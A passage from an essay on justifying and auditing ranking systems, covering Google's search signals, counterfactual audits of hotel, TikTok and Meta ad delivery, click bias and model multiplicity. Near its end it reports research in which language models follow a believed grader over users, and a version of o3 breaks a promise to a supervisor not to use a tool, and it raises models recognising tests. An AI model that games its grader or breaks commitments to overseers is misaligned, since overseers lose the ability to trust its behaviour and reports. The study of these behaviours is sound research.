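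Rudin limits the argument to high-stakes decisions, and comparisons of simple and complex lending models test it more directly. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction and counts online advertising as low-stakes. A list of hotels seems similar to advertising for a traveller, who loses little if the order is poor, but a hotelier whose bookings depend on the list might consider the stakes high.

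### Google's hand-crafted signals

Google has kept much of its search ranking readable so that its engineers can repair it. The Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) contains notes of a conversation between Kim and an expert witness. It was an exhibit in the American antitrust case in which Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google uses the word *signal* for a measured property that feeds into the ranking. According to the notes, almost every signal apart from RankBrain and DeepRank, which are built on language models, is "hand-crafted", so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". Kim considered Microsoft's more heavily learned systems hard to repair.

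The Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes an internal window that shows engineers how Google scored the results of a search. When Nayak typed in a search, the window listed the ten results with each one's total score and its score on every top-level signal. It can also show any two results side by side. Google computes each top-level signal as a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals, of which it has over 100, so every doubling of a given raw signal adds the same amount. Google also designs signals so that an increase always moves a page in the same direction. This design is quite close to a generalized additive model.

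Navboost, one of the best-known signals, records how often people click a given page after a given search. The former Google engineer Eric Lehman, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*, described it as "just a big table".

Nayak also gave an example of a repair that readable signals make easier. One signal scored a page partly by how many other pages linked to it. Advertisers then built large sites full of useless articles to attract searchers and show them ads. Engineers responded by writing new signals that favoured better material.

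Even a "hand-crafted" model has some numbers that are fitted to data. According to Kim's notes, engineers usually pick the general shape of a curve, often an S-shape, and for most signals use regression to fit it to data on pages, clicks and human ratings. An engineer can therefore see how a signal behaves and adjust it, but may have no better reason for a curve's exact steepness than that it fitted the data.

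The notes are unsworn, and Google had an interest in stressing its engineers' labour, because it was resisting orders to share data that rivals might use to copy its ranking. They are still good evidence that readable parts are compatible with quality on a very large scale. *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), the remedies opinion, repeats an earlier finding that Google has "the industry's highest quality search engine". The evidence doesn't establish that readability produced the quality, since Google also had far more data than its rivals. Being able to repair a ranking also doesn't make it fair, because an engineer may know exactly which signal pushed a shop down the page without having asked whether the signal should have that effect.

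Google's engineers can read ranking signals that the public can't. In its appeal, Google argues that handing over data such as its spam scores would let spammers work out how parts of the ranking operate, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*. Rudin answers this kind of worry by arguing that people can game a score only if it measures the wrong thing. Raising a credit score, for example, ought to require becoming a better borrower. This answer works for price, since a hotel that games a price factor has to lower its price, but not for links, which are only a sign of quality and which anyone can manufacture. A regulator could still read such a model in confidence, as the experts in the Trivago case did.

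### Learned scores inside a readable sum

Some of Google's inputs are outputs of opaque models. Mehta's opinion describes RankEmbed as an "AI-based, deep-learning system" that Google trained on 70 days of search logs and scores from human raters. It turns the search and the page into lists of numbers and measures how close they are, which lets it find relevant pages that don't contain the search words. An engineer looking at the total can see how much RankEmbed contributed, but not why it scored one page higher than another.

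The same thing could happen at the hotel site. Its ranker might add up three curves, for price, commission and "match with the traveller's request", with a language model supplying the match score. If a traveller asks for somewhere quiet to finish a book, that score will probably decide the order. The site could publish all three curves and still be unable to tell the owner of hotel A why the hotel scored 0.4 for match.

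One reply is that the sum at least limits the problem. The site can cap the weight on the match score, compare the rankings with and without it, and remove it if it causes problems. These steps are harder when one network produces the whole ranking. The site can also state truthfully how much the match score counts, which would partly meet Article 5.

Another is to break the learned score into parts that people recognise, as Google has tried to do. The notes on Kim's call mention eDeepRank, a system designed to split signals from language models into components "to make them more transparent". Nayak's notes record that engineers could break DeepRank's output into signals resembling the traditional ones, and that combining the two kinds improved results. Zhuang and colleagues also got better results when they fed their curves into an opaque network. Neither set of notes reports how much of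 DeepRank the recognisable parts account for, and any remainder is as opaque as before.

A purist could insist that every input be readable, including the inputs used to compute other inputs. That is feasible for a site that ranks on price, distance and review scores, and for most lenders. It would make a search engine much worse, because nobody has a short list of named factors that captures what a sentence means. Google appears to be moving away from readable inputs. In January 2025, according to the Department of Justice's notes, it was rethinking its search system "from the ground-up", with language models in a more prominent role.

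Even the people who run a learned signal may know it mainly by its results, and they can disagree about those. Mehta found that RankEmbed had particularly helped Google with rare searches, but according to notes of Nayak's call, it can perform poorly on them. Both may be true, since a system can do better than its predecessor and still do badly, or the two statements may refer to different versions. Running the model on a few thousand rare searches would settle the question, which reading its weights would not.

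## The view that tested behaviour should be justified: counterfactual audits

An auditor could settle a question about commission at the hotel site in the same way, without reading any weights. On the fourth view, the operator has to justify how changing only a hotel's commission affects its place in the ranking. Hotels gain or lose bookings because of their place, so a regulator who knows how the ranking responds to a change knows what to ask about, even without knowing how the model works internally.

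The same test works on a hand-set formula, a sum of curves or a network with 35,000 connections. It would expose a strange rule about photographs as readily as one about commission. Bordt and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test. The auditor must still choose, for example, how far to raise the commission and in which searches.

### Three things called counterfactual

A *counterfactual* statement is about what would have happened if something had been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose giving individuals such statements to help them understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. With the refitted weights, hotel B leads hotel A by 0.03. The site could truthfully tell A's owner that A would have come first with a commission score just above 0.3 instead of 0.2, with a review score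 just above 0.7 instead of 0.6, or with a slightly better price. A site that wants more commission will presumably choose the explanation about commission.

A *counterfactual audit* repeats the comparison over hundreds or thousands of cases to check for a pattern. It is meant for a regulator, who wants to know how the ranking treats hotels in general.

A causal claim about the world must also account for how changing one input could affect others. If A's owner paid more commission, the owner might raise the room price to cover it. Raising A's commission score from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.03 to its total, but a fall in price fit from 0.9 to 0.8 subtracts 0.04, so A's total would be 0.01 lower than before. An audit that held the price fixed would show a gain, which is correct for the ranking but would mislead an owner deciding whether to pay more commission.

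### The steps of an audit

The design is older than learned rankers. In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that employers called back applicants with distinctively White-sounding names more often than applicants with Black-sounding names and otherwise identical résumés. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, adapt this method to software that ranks job applicants. Most of the team works for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. At the hotel site, an audit could go as follows:

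1. Choose the attribute, such as a rise in commission from 10% to 15% of the room price.
2. Build the pairs. Take 1,000 past searches, pick one hotel at random from each, and copy the search with only that hotel's commission raised.
3. Hold the rest fixed, including the model, the dates, the traveller and the rival hotels.
4. Record the hotel's place in both versions.
5. Test whether chance could explain the pattern.
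6. Compare the result with a tolerance set before anyone saw the data.

Holding everything else fixed is hard on a live system, where prices and rivals change by the minute. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how an AI search tool credits its sources, deals with this by replaying a frozen session with live search switched off. Before each run, a program compares the altered record with the original and stops the trial if any undeclared field has changed. All 452 trials passed this check.

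*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) warns that the average change in rank is dominated by moves deep in the list, which have little practical effect. A hotel that slips from 400th to 450th loses almost nothing, while one that slips from 3rd to 30th may lose most of its bookings. The auditor should therefore also count how often a hotel enters or leaves the first page.

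Yashwant and colleagues sort their results into "pass", "investigate" and "fail". They illustrate the method with 100 synthetic applicants, five jobs and 90 comparisons. They correct for the number of tests because, at the usual 5% level, 90 tests of a neutral system would produce four or five false alarms on average. Two measures still gave borderline results, one of them for the neutral résumés, which had no added demographic detail. Without the neutral résumés, an auditor might have mistaken ordinary instability for bias.

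### What 1,000 pairs can show

Suppose that raising the commission lifts the hotel in 180 searches, lowers it in 100 and leaves it where it was in 720. A *sign test* sets aside the unchanged cases and asks whether the other 280 moves look like tosses of a fair coin. A fair coin would give about 140 rises, with a standard deviation of √280 / 2, or about 8.4. The result is

z = (180 − 140) / 8.4 ≈ 4.8

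A gap of 4.8 standard deviations in either direction would arise by chance about twice in a million audits. The regulator may conclude that, in searches like these, a rise in commission of this size moves hotels up more often than down.

The regulator cannot conclude that hotels gain on average, because the test doesn't measure how far each hotel moves. If each rising hotel gained one place and each falling hotel lost two, the hotels would gain 180 places in total and lose 200, so paying more would leave the average hotel slightly lower in the ranking.

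The direction of the moves is separate from how often they happen. *Do Search-Augmented Recommenders Use the Latest Search Episode?* (2026) makes this distinction for a similar pair of measures. Commission changed the hotel's place in 28% of searches. If those changes had been split evenly, with 140 rises and 140 falls, z would have been zero, and a site that reported only the sign test could have given the impression that commission had no influence.

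The 100 falls also need an explanation. They couldn't happen under the refitted formula, where more commission always adds to a hotel's score. Perhaps the site shuffles its results a little, which the auditor could check by running the same searches twice. Otherwise the model must have learned that high commission is a bad sign in some circumstances, and the auditor would want to know which.

The z value also doesn't measure how much commission matters. Ten times as many searches with the same proportions would raise z to about 15, though commission would matter no more than before. (It would also be misleadingly high if the same twenty hotels kept recurring across the 1,000 searches.) Because z doesn't measure importance, the audit needs a tolerance. If the site had agreed that this rise in commission would lift a hotel in at most 10% of searches, the observed 18% would be a clear breach,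 since the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. If the limit were 17%, the same audit couldn't show whether the site had breached it.

### A test for feeds, with a guarantee

A social media feed gives each user different posts, so an auditor can't simply track one item's rank. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) offers a method for auditing any rule that requires similar feeds for two kinds of user. For example, a rule might require left-leaning and right-leaning users to see similar medical advice about COVID-19. The auditor invents pairs of users, runs the platform's algorithm on them and compares the resulting feeds.

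Cen and Shah define similarity by the effect on people's decisions. Two feeds are similar enough if nobody could confidently tell, from the decisions of people who had read them, that the feeds came from different inputs. Since the auditor can't observe those decisions, the method treats each feed as a sample of *m* posts drawn from a distribution with unknown parameters θ. The auditor estimates θ from each feed, and the platform fails if

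(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ I(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/m) χ²_r(1 − ε)

The left side is the gap between the two estimates, scaled by the *Fisher information* I, which measures how precisely θ can be estimated from the posts. On the right, *r* is the number of parameters, ε is the rate of false alarms the auditor will accept, and χ² is a standard statistical threshold.

In the simplest case, each post has a score for how strongly it favours vaccination, the scores follow a bell curve with a known spread σ, and θ is their average. With ε at 5%, the platform fails if the two averages differ by at least σ√(7.68/m). For feeds of m = 50 posts and a spread of 0.5, the limit is about 0.20, so averages of 0.4 and 0.1 would fail. With a spread of 1, the limit is about 0.39 and the same averages would pass. Cen and Shah welcome the higher limit for more varied feeds because it gives platforms a reason to show everyone a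 wider mix of views, but a platform could pass this way without narrowing the gap between the two groups' averages.

Their theorem guarantees that, as the number of posts grows, the chance of failing a platform over a pair that it treats alike is at most ε. When θ is a single number, the test also becomes as good at catching violations as any unbiased test. They argue that a pass protects even the "most gullible user", whose beliefs follow the feed more closely than anyone else's.

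The guarantee is strongest against false alarms, which mostly protects platforms. With only ten posts and a spread of 0.5, the limit rises to about 0.44, so a platform can pass because the auditor has too little evidence. The proof also assumes that the posts are independent draws from a well-behaved family of distributions, but feeds such as X's adjust a post's score according to the other posts in the batch. Cen and Shah ran no experiments, and they leave it to others to construct realistic pairs. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) avoids the need for a second user by comparing each feed with one from a baseline algorithm.

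### Two audits of TikTok

Cen and Shah's test also ignores the order of the feed unless the auditor records each post's position, and the difference between feeds can lie in their order. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, used software-run accounts to search for partisan channels and watch 50 of those channels' videos a day for at least three days. They then checked TikTok's recommendations to see whether the training had worked. Nine left-leaning and eight right-leaning accounts passed. In April 2025 these accounts and five untrained ones opened the comments on 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 US election.

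Left and right accounts saw nearly the same comments. Yan and Wu tested whether the order differed by comparing differences in order between left and right accounts with those among accounts on the same side, since two similar accounts may also see different orders. Their statistic is zero when accounts on opposite sides differ no more than accounts on the same side, and it can't exceed 1. It was close to zero for the typical video but above 0.25 for more than a quarter of the videos.

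On five videos examined more closely, right-leaning accounts sometimes saw right-leaning comments nearer the top, while results for left-leaning comments were mixed. The audit is good evidence that an account's history can change the order of comments. It can't be used to tell which part of the history did so, because the accounts differed in about 150 watched videos and several searches.

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested the Digital Services Act's rule that platforms may not show minors advertisements based on profiling. They paired accounts aged 16 or 17 with accounts aged 20 or 21, gave both accounts in each pair the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming), and ran each pair for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. A vision-language model classified the 7,095 videos shown to the accounts, and its labels for the type of advertisement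 matched those of human checkers about nine times in ten.

The Act counts something as an advertisement only if the platform receives payment to promote it. The three minors saw 28 such advertisements, four of which matched their interests. They also saw 237 videos in which creators or brands promoted products without paying TikTok, and 217 of those matched. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok formally complies with a rule that misses most of the commercial content reaching minors.

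The finding about the 237 videos is strong, but the finding about compliance is weaker than it sounds. One minor saw 21 of the 28 paid advertisements and another saw none. Of the seven shown to the minor interested in gaming, three were about gaming. That is a higher rate than for the other minors, but Solarova and colleagues rightly consider the numbers too small to rely on.

### Meta's housing advertisements

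In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, alleging that its system for choosing who sees housing advertisements discriminated by race and sex, among other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta had to build a system that brings an advertisement's *actual audience* closer to its *eligible audience* (the recently active users who fit the advertiser's targeting).

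The agreed measure, *variance*, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the advertisement's showings. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, weighted by how many advertisements they see, but men receive only 40% of an advertisement's showings. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%, because a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives the targets for the end of 2023 as a variance of 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of housing advertisements, and by estimated race for 81.0%. An outside reviewer would check the figures, with court oversight until 27 June 2026.

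Meta could meet these targets without explaining why its model had favoured one group or how much weight the model gave to any factor. The government got a measurable change in results instead of an explanation.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the new system with 36 pairs of advertisements. The advertisements in each pair were identical, except that the team labelled one as a housing advertisement, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. This result is partly a product of the method, because the team had no access to Meta's figures for the eligible audience and estimated them from the advertisements that the system had already adjusted. The results on reach and cost don't depend on that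 estimate. With the system on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more.

Some of this follows from the choice of target. The settlement counts showings, not people, so an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would be perfectly balanced. It also gives equal weight to every advertisement above a minimum size. In a sample of Meta's political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings, so Meta could in theory meet the target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. A platform can also reduce variance by showing an advertisement less to everyone. In four of six tests with an advertisement for a hair product, both groups being compared saw it less.

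Meta also said it would voluntarily extend the system to advertisements for jobs and credit. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as housing, Black users made up 43–44% of its audience. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without any label. An outcome target seems to have changed Meta's system much more where a court could enforce it than where compliance was voluntary.

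### Limits of paired tests

An auditor can easily create an unrealistic pair. A hostel with a luxury hotel's price but its own photographs resembles nothing in the training data, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how it treats real hotels. It is even harder to change only one detail in text. Yashwant and colleagues warn that a language model asked to add a demographic detail to a résumé may also change how qualified the applicant sounds, so they have it write a neutral résumé before adding the detail.

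Correlated attributes cause a deeper problem. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the site's ranking disadvantages independent hotels. The auditor switches a hotel's label from "independent" to "chain", and the ranking doesn't change, because the model never receives the label. But chains have more reviews and better photographs, and the model ranks hotels higher for both, so independents may still rank far lower.

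The auditor could change the reviews and photographs too, but would then have to decide which differences come from being independent and which come from being a worse hotel. *Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017, requires a decision to stay the same when a person's protected attribute changes and only the facts that the attribute doesn't influence are held fixed. Applying it to hotels would take a theory of how being independent affects a hotel's reviews and photographs. A target like the one in Meta's settlement detects the disadvantage without such a theory, but doesn't identify the cause.

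Audit results also go out of date. Cen and Shah's method needs only inputs and outputs, so it still works after a platform changes its algorithm, but a pass on the old version doesn't cover the new one. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026), which tests AI agents that read ranked material, recommends repeating an audit after any change of model or prompt and warns against treating an audit as a certificate. The hotel site could run the same 1,000 pairs before each release with little effort.

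Outsiders have a much harder time because they can't raise a hotel's commission, and test accounts are slow. Two accounts in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) needed more than 200 hours to collect some 4,000 posts. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) improves the quality of such tests by cloning a trained TikTok account, so both copies start from the same history. Fake accounts may break a platform's terms, although Solarova and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act permits this for research on systemic risks.

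An official role doesn't guarantee access either. According to Imana and colleagues, the reviewer of Meta's system works from totals that Meta supplies and runs no test advertisements, so it can check Meta's arithmetic but has little means of checking the data. A regulator would do better to query the model directly, as long as it can confirm that the operator uses the same model on real customers. This matters equally for tests of fair lending and of Google's compliance with competition rules.

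### Which changes ought to matter

Like an attribution share, the figure of 180 rises can be judged only against a view of what commission ought to do.

| What the audit finds | If the site promises good value for travellers | If the site announces that hotels can pay for a better place |
|---|---|---|
| Better reviews lift a hotel | Expected | Acceptable |
| Higher commission lifts a hotel | Needs a defence | Expected |
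| Higher commission lowers a hotel | Puzzling | Needs a defence |
| The owner's ethnicity moves a hotel | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sometimes the law supplies the purpose instead of the operator. It determines the answer in the bottom row, as it did for Meta's housing advertisements, and no declared purpose could change that. For most commercial factors, though, the law doesn't specify how much they should count, so the auditor needs the operator's statement to choose a tolerance. A promise to use commission only as a tie-breaker is precise enough, because the auditor can check whether the hotels that changed places in the 180 searches had been tied.

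Before releasing a model, the site can run the same pairs through all the models that serve travellers equally well. If the higher commission moved hotels up the ranking in only 40 of the 1,000 searches under a second model, the site would need a good reason to release the first.

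## Whether the training objective settles what the model learns

If the site's purpose had determined which model it got, the site would never face a choice between two such models. The argument from purpose assumes that the purpose does determine the model, or nearly does. Its second premise is that the training objective expresses the declared purpose, and its third is that the model learned the training objective. If both hold, good test results do much to justify the weights, as supporters of the most permissive view believe. If either fails, a regulator needs another way to find out what the model favours, which the other three views try to provide.

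### Clicks and the place on the page

Suppose the site trains its ranker on clicks, because travellers click on hotels that suit them. Travellers also click on whatever is at the top. The usual description of this is the *position-based model*, in which people click on a hotel only if they look at it and it suits them:

chance of a click = chance of looking at that position × chance that the hotel suits

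*Propensity SVM-Rank* and similar methods use a simple formula for the chance that a traveller looks at a hotel, which is 1 divided by the hotel's rank, raised to a power that reflects how strong the position bias is (*Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, 2020). With a power of 1, everyone looks at first place and a quarter of travellers look at fourth. Suppose a site has always put hotel A first and hotel B fourth, and that A suits 20% of travellers and B suits 40%. If travellers click on every hotel they look at that suits them, 1,000 searches produce about 200 clicks for A and 100 for B.

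| | Travellers who look | Share it suits | Clicks | Weight per click | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A, first place | 1,000 | 20% | **200** | 1 | 200 |
| Hotel B, fourth place | 250 | 40% | 100 | 4 | **400** |

A ranker that treats clicks as a direct measure of quality rates item A as twice as good as item B, even though B suits twice as many people. It then keeps A at the top, where A gets more clicks.

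The standard correction for position bias is *inverse propensity weighting*, which *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) developed for rankers. If *p* is the chance that someone looks at a position, each click there is weighted by 1/*p*. A hotel that suits a share *r* of travellers gets clicks at the rate *p* × *r*, and dividing by *p* leaves *r*.

*p* is hard to find. The clicks in the table fit another explanation equally well, in which everyone looks at both positions and B suits only 10% of travellers. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) proves that clicks can't distinguish between such explanations if every item stays in one position and has nothing in common with items in other positions. The operator has to swap some items between positions or rely on similar items having appeared in different positions. The proof concerns a type of model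 that Airbnb has used, in which one network scores the item and another estimates the effect of its position.

Some operators base the weights on click counts instead of estimates of *p*. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) describes a search ranker whose estimates didn't fall with position as they should have, perhaps because the logs also contained invalid and malicious clicks. Its team used the number of clicks at each position instead, which gave weights rising from 1 in first place to 2.51 in tenth. But top positions get more clicks partly because better pages tend to be there. At the hotel site, the plain ratio of clicks would give each click on B a weight of 2, and the two hotels would tie.

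Even a successful correction may not serve the purpose. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) uses data released by the Chinese search engine Baidu, with clicks from 1.2 billion search sessions and experts' relevance ratings for about 7,000 searches. Position bias was strong by all four methods of estimating it, and correcting for it made the models better at predicting clicks, but did not reliably make the results more relevant by the experts' ratings. On a measure that rises when relevant pages are near the top, one language model that learned from whole lists scored 8.48 without any correction and 7.45 with inverse propensity weighting. Another that learned from one page at a time fell from 7.25 to 6.30, which is worse than shuffling the pages (about 6.69). BM25, the formula from the 1990s, beat every model in the study that was trained on clicks,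 even with untuned constants.

The team couldn't say why. The experts rated many pages from far down the list of candidates, and these may differ from the top-ten pages that people clicked on. Experts and searchers may also want different things, in which case a company that promises relevant results should specify who judges relevance. This is one dataset from one search engine, but it shows that better click prediction isn't evidence of more relevant results.

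### What people engage with and what they say they want

Position bias is a measurement error that an operator can in principle correct. People also freely engage with things they would rather not see, and this problem is harder to deal with.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension hid and collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user first. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

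The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers about the most recent tweets (the chronological set) varied. Users rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than those in the chronological set. The engagement-based selection also contained more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking. The ranking seems to have achieved what Twitter trained it for, while giving people political tweets that they said they wanted less.

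The experiment compared whole rankings, so it can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the weights Twitter set by hand. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Still, the finding seriously weakens an operator's claim that engagement proves users are getting what they want.

Milli and colleagues simulated an obvious remedy, which is to rank tweets by survey answers instead of engagement. They took the roughly twenty tweets that each user had rated and kept the ten that the user most wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. If the purpose is "to serve the public conversation", as Twitter's engineers put it, a feed with fewer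 opponents may serve that purpose less well. The pool was small, though, and may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers chose to break ties in favour of less hostile tweets, a decision they could give a reason for, hostility fell greatly without the same loss of opponents' tweets.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose the second premise holds, and bookings reflect good value perfectly. The site trains two rankers on the same bookings, and one comes to rely on price while the other comes to rely on reviews. The site tests both on 1,000 past searches, each with one hotel the traveller booked and one the traveller passed over.

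| The booked hotel was | Searches | Price model right | Review model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on both price and reviews | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Better on price only | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Better on reviews only | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Worse on both | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | **800** | **800** |

Both models are right 80% of the time, but they disagree on 200 searches. In those searches, hotel A has the better price fit and hotel B has the better reviews, so the price model ranks A first and the review model ranks B first. The training objective gives no reason to prefer either model.

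*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification. A training task is *underspecified* if many different models do equally well at it. The existence of those models is called *model multiplicity*. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found that equally good models for predicting reoffending can make sharply conflicting predictions about individuals, and it recommends that developers measure and report these conflicts.

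Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. When they order a pair differently, one of them is wrong, so the share of pairs they disagree on can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Airbnb's map-ranking model picked the booked listing 88% of the time, so another model with the same accuracy could reverse its choice in up to 24% of pairs.

Pyreddy, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Consistency and Variation in Kernel Neural Ranking Model*, trained one neural ranking model 50 times on clicks from the Chinese search engine Sogou, changing only the random numbers it started from. The 50 versions did about equally well. Their mean score was 0.355, with a standard deviation of 0.007, on a measure that averages 1 divided by the position of the page the user clicked. But when the team compared ten of the versions on 1,000 test searches, all ten ranked the same page first in only about 5% of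 the searches. In 15%, the ten versions put more than five different pages first.

The learned weights also fell into two distinct, equally effective patterns. An operator who had trained the network only once would have seen one pattern and could easily have assumed that ranking by relevance requires it. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports a similar result outside ranking. Among models with nearly identical accuracy, the same feature was the most important of twenty in one model and eleventh in another.

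### What a purpose can justify

One response is that the purpose justifies the whole set of good models, and that any of them will do. Researchers call this set the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The response is correct, but it does little to justify hotel A's ranking to its owner.

A purpose can justify the many things that good models agree on, as well as a model's membership of the set. If every model that serves travellers well puts B above A, the site can tell A's owner that any good ranking would have done the same. It can't say this if some of those models put A above B. Likewise, if even the good model that relies least on commission still relies on it a little, perhaps because hotels that pay more also cancel fewer bookings, then good value seems to require that much reliance, and any more is the site's choice.

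Nobody can list all the good versions of a neural network, so in practice the site would have to retrain its model several times and check what stays the same. Ten versions that agree are decent evidence but not proof, since an eleventh might differ. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) lists more efficient ways of auditing multiplicity as an open problem.

When equally good models produce different rankings, the site needs a reason beyond the training objective for choosing one. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, see this as an opportunity, because a developer can pick the fairest model, or one in which a better value on an input never lowers anyone's score, without losing performance.

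The site could also average the models' scores. When Pyreddy and colleagues did this with ten versions, five from each pattern, the result reached 0.404, well above the best single version (0.370). So some of the disagreement between the single versions was error, and averaging served searchers better. An operator who releases a single version without trying this has a weak case for justifying that version by its purpose.

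It is less clear whether an arbitrary choice between equally good models wrongs anyone. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) treats it as a potential harm to individuals, and gives the example of a refused borrower whom an equally good model would have approved. A ranking is different because one hotel has to come second, whether that is hotel A under the review model or hotel B under the price model. Rotating between equally good models would stop the same hotels from losing every close comparison, and the EU guidelines already allow some shuffling if the site discloses it.

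### Habits that training never rewarded

A model can also pick up habits that its training objective doesn't specify. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each question included an answer supposedly suggested by another person, and training rewarded only correct answers. In a later test, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion if the suggestions during training had been right at least half the time, but not if they had been right a quarter of the time, which is no better than guessing.

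They describe the process with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can read off the output, such as agreeing with the suggestion,

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where *s* is how much of the trait an output has and ω is the factor by which one training step multiplies that output's probability. Suppose a model is equally likely to produce two rankings, and only the first favours high-commission hotels (*s* = 1 and *s* = 0). If a training step raises the first to 60%, ω is 1.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, the covariance is 0.1, and the average trait rises from 0.5 to 0.6. It makes no difference whether commission had anything to do with the reward. If hotels that pay more also happen to be closer to the station, training on bookings could favour commission along with location. The equation accounts for each step after the fact and can't forecast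 a whole training run, so Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training.

Language models may also have some idea of how developers train and grade them, and can act on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect this, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

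A team from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model was seeking reward by changing what it believed about its grader. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. A reward-seeking model should use whichever style it believes the grader prefers. They tested four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, all from a single training run without safety training, and averaged the results of 14 coding tests. Later versions followed the grader's preference more, whether it conflicted with the preferences of users, those of OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the conflict was between two of those three instead, behavior changed much less from version to version.

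In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time if those preferences were swapped. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

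The study has almost no bearing on a network like Airbnb's, whose inputs describe only listings and searches, so it has no beliefs about a grader to act on. Such a network can still exploit faults in its labels, but only by fitting whatever features correlate with them. The study matters more for a language-model ranker, which may have learned to seek reward in earlier training even if the hotel site never trains it. *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model, suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training by reward becomes more varied. If so, a ranker trained only to order hotels is unlikely to seek reward, and a general-purpose model is more likely to.

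Højmark and colleagues studied one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and didn't test ranking. But their results give a regulator reason to ask whether a language-model ranker could recognise a validation test. If it could, a good score on the test might not predict how it ranks hotels for real travellers.

### Testing the purpose directly

Supporters of the most permissive view have a good reply to most of this. An operator needs the second and third premises only if it has measured only the proxy. If the site runs a randomised trial and travellers report better value with the new ranking, it no longer matters much whether clicks were a good stand-in for value or whether the model learned to predict them. The trial tests the whole step from purpose to behaviour. It would have caught the problems in the Baidu and Twitter data, and it fits design publicity, which requires published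 goals and results.

The trial has to measure the outcome stated in the purpose, for the people the purpose is meant to serve. If the purpose is to help travellers find good value, the site has to ask them about value after their stay. It also has to find out why some people left without booking, since ratings come only from those who booked. The site should keep these answers out of training, because once it trains on them they become another proxy and it needs a new check.

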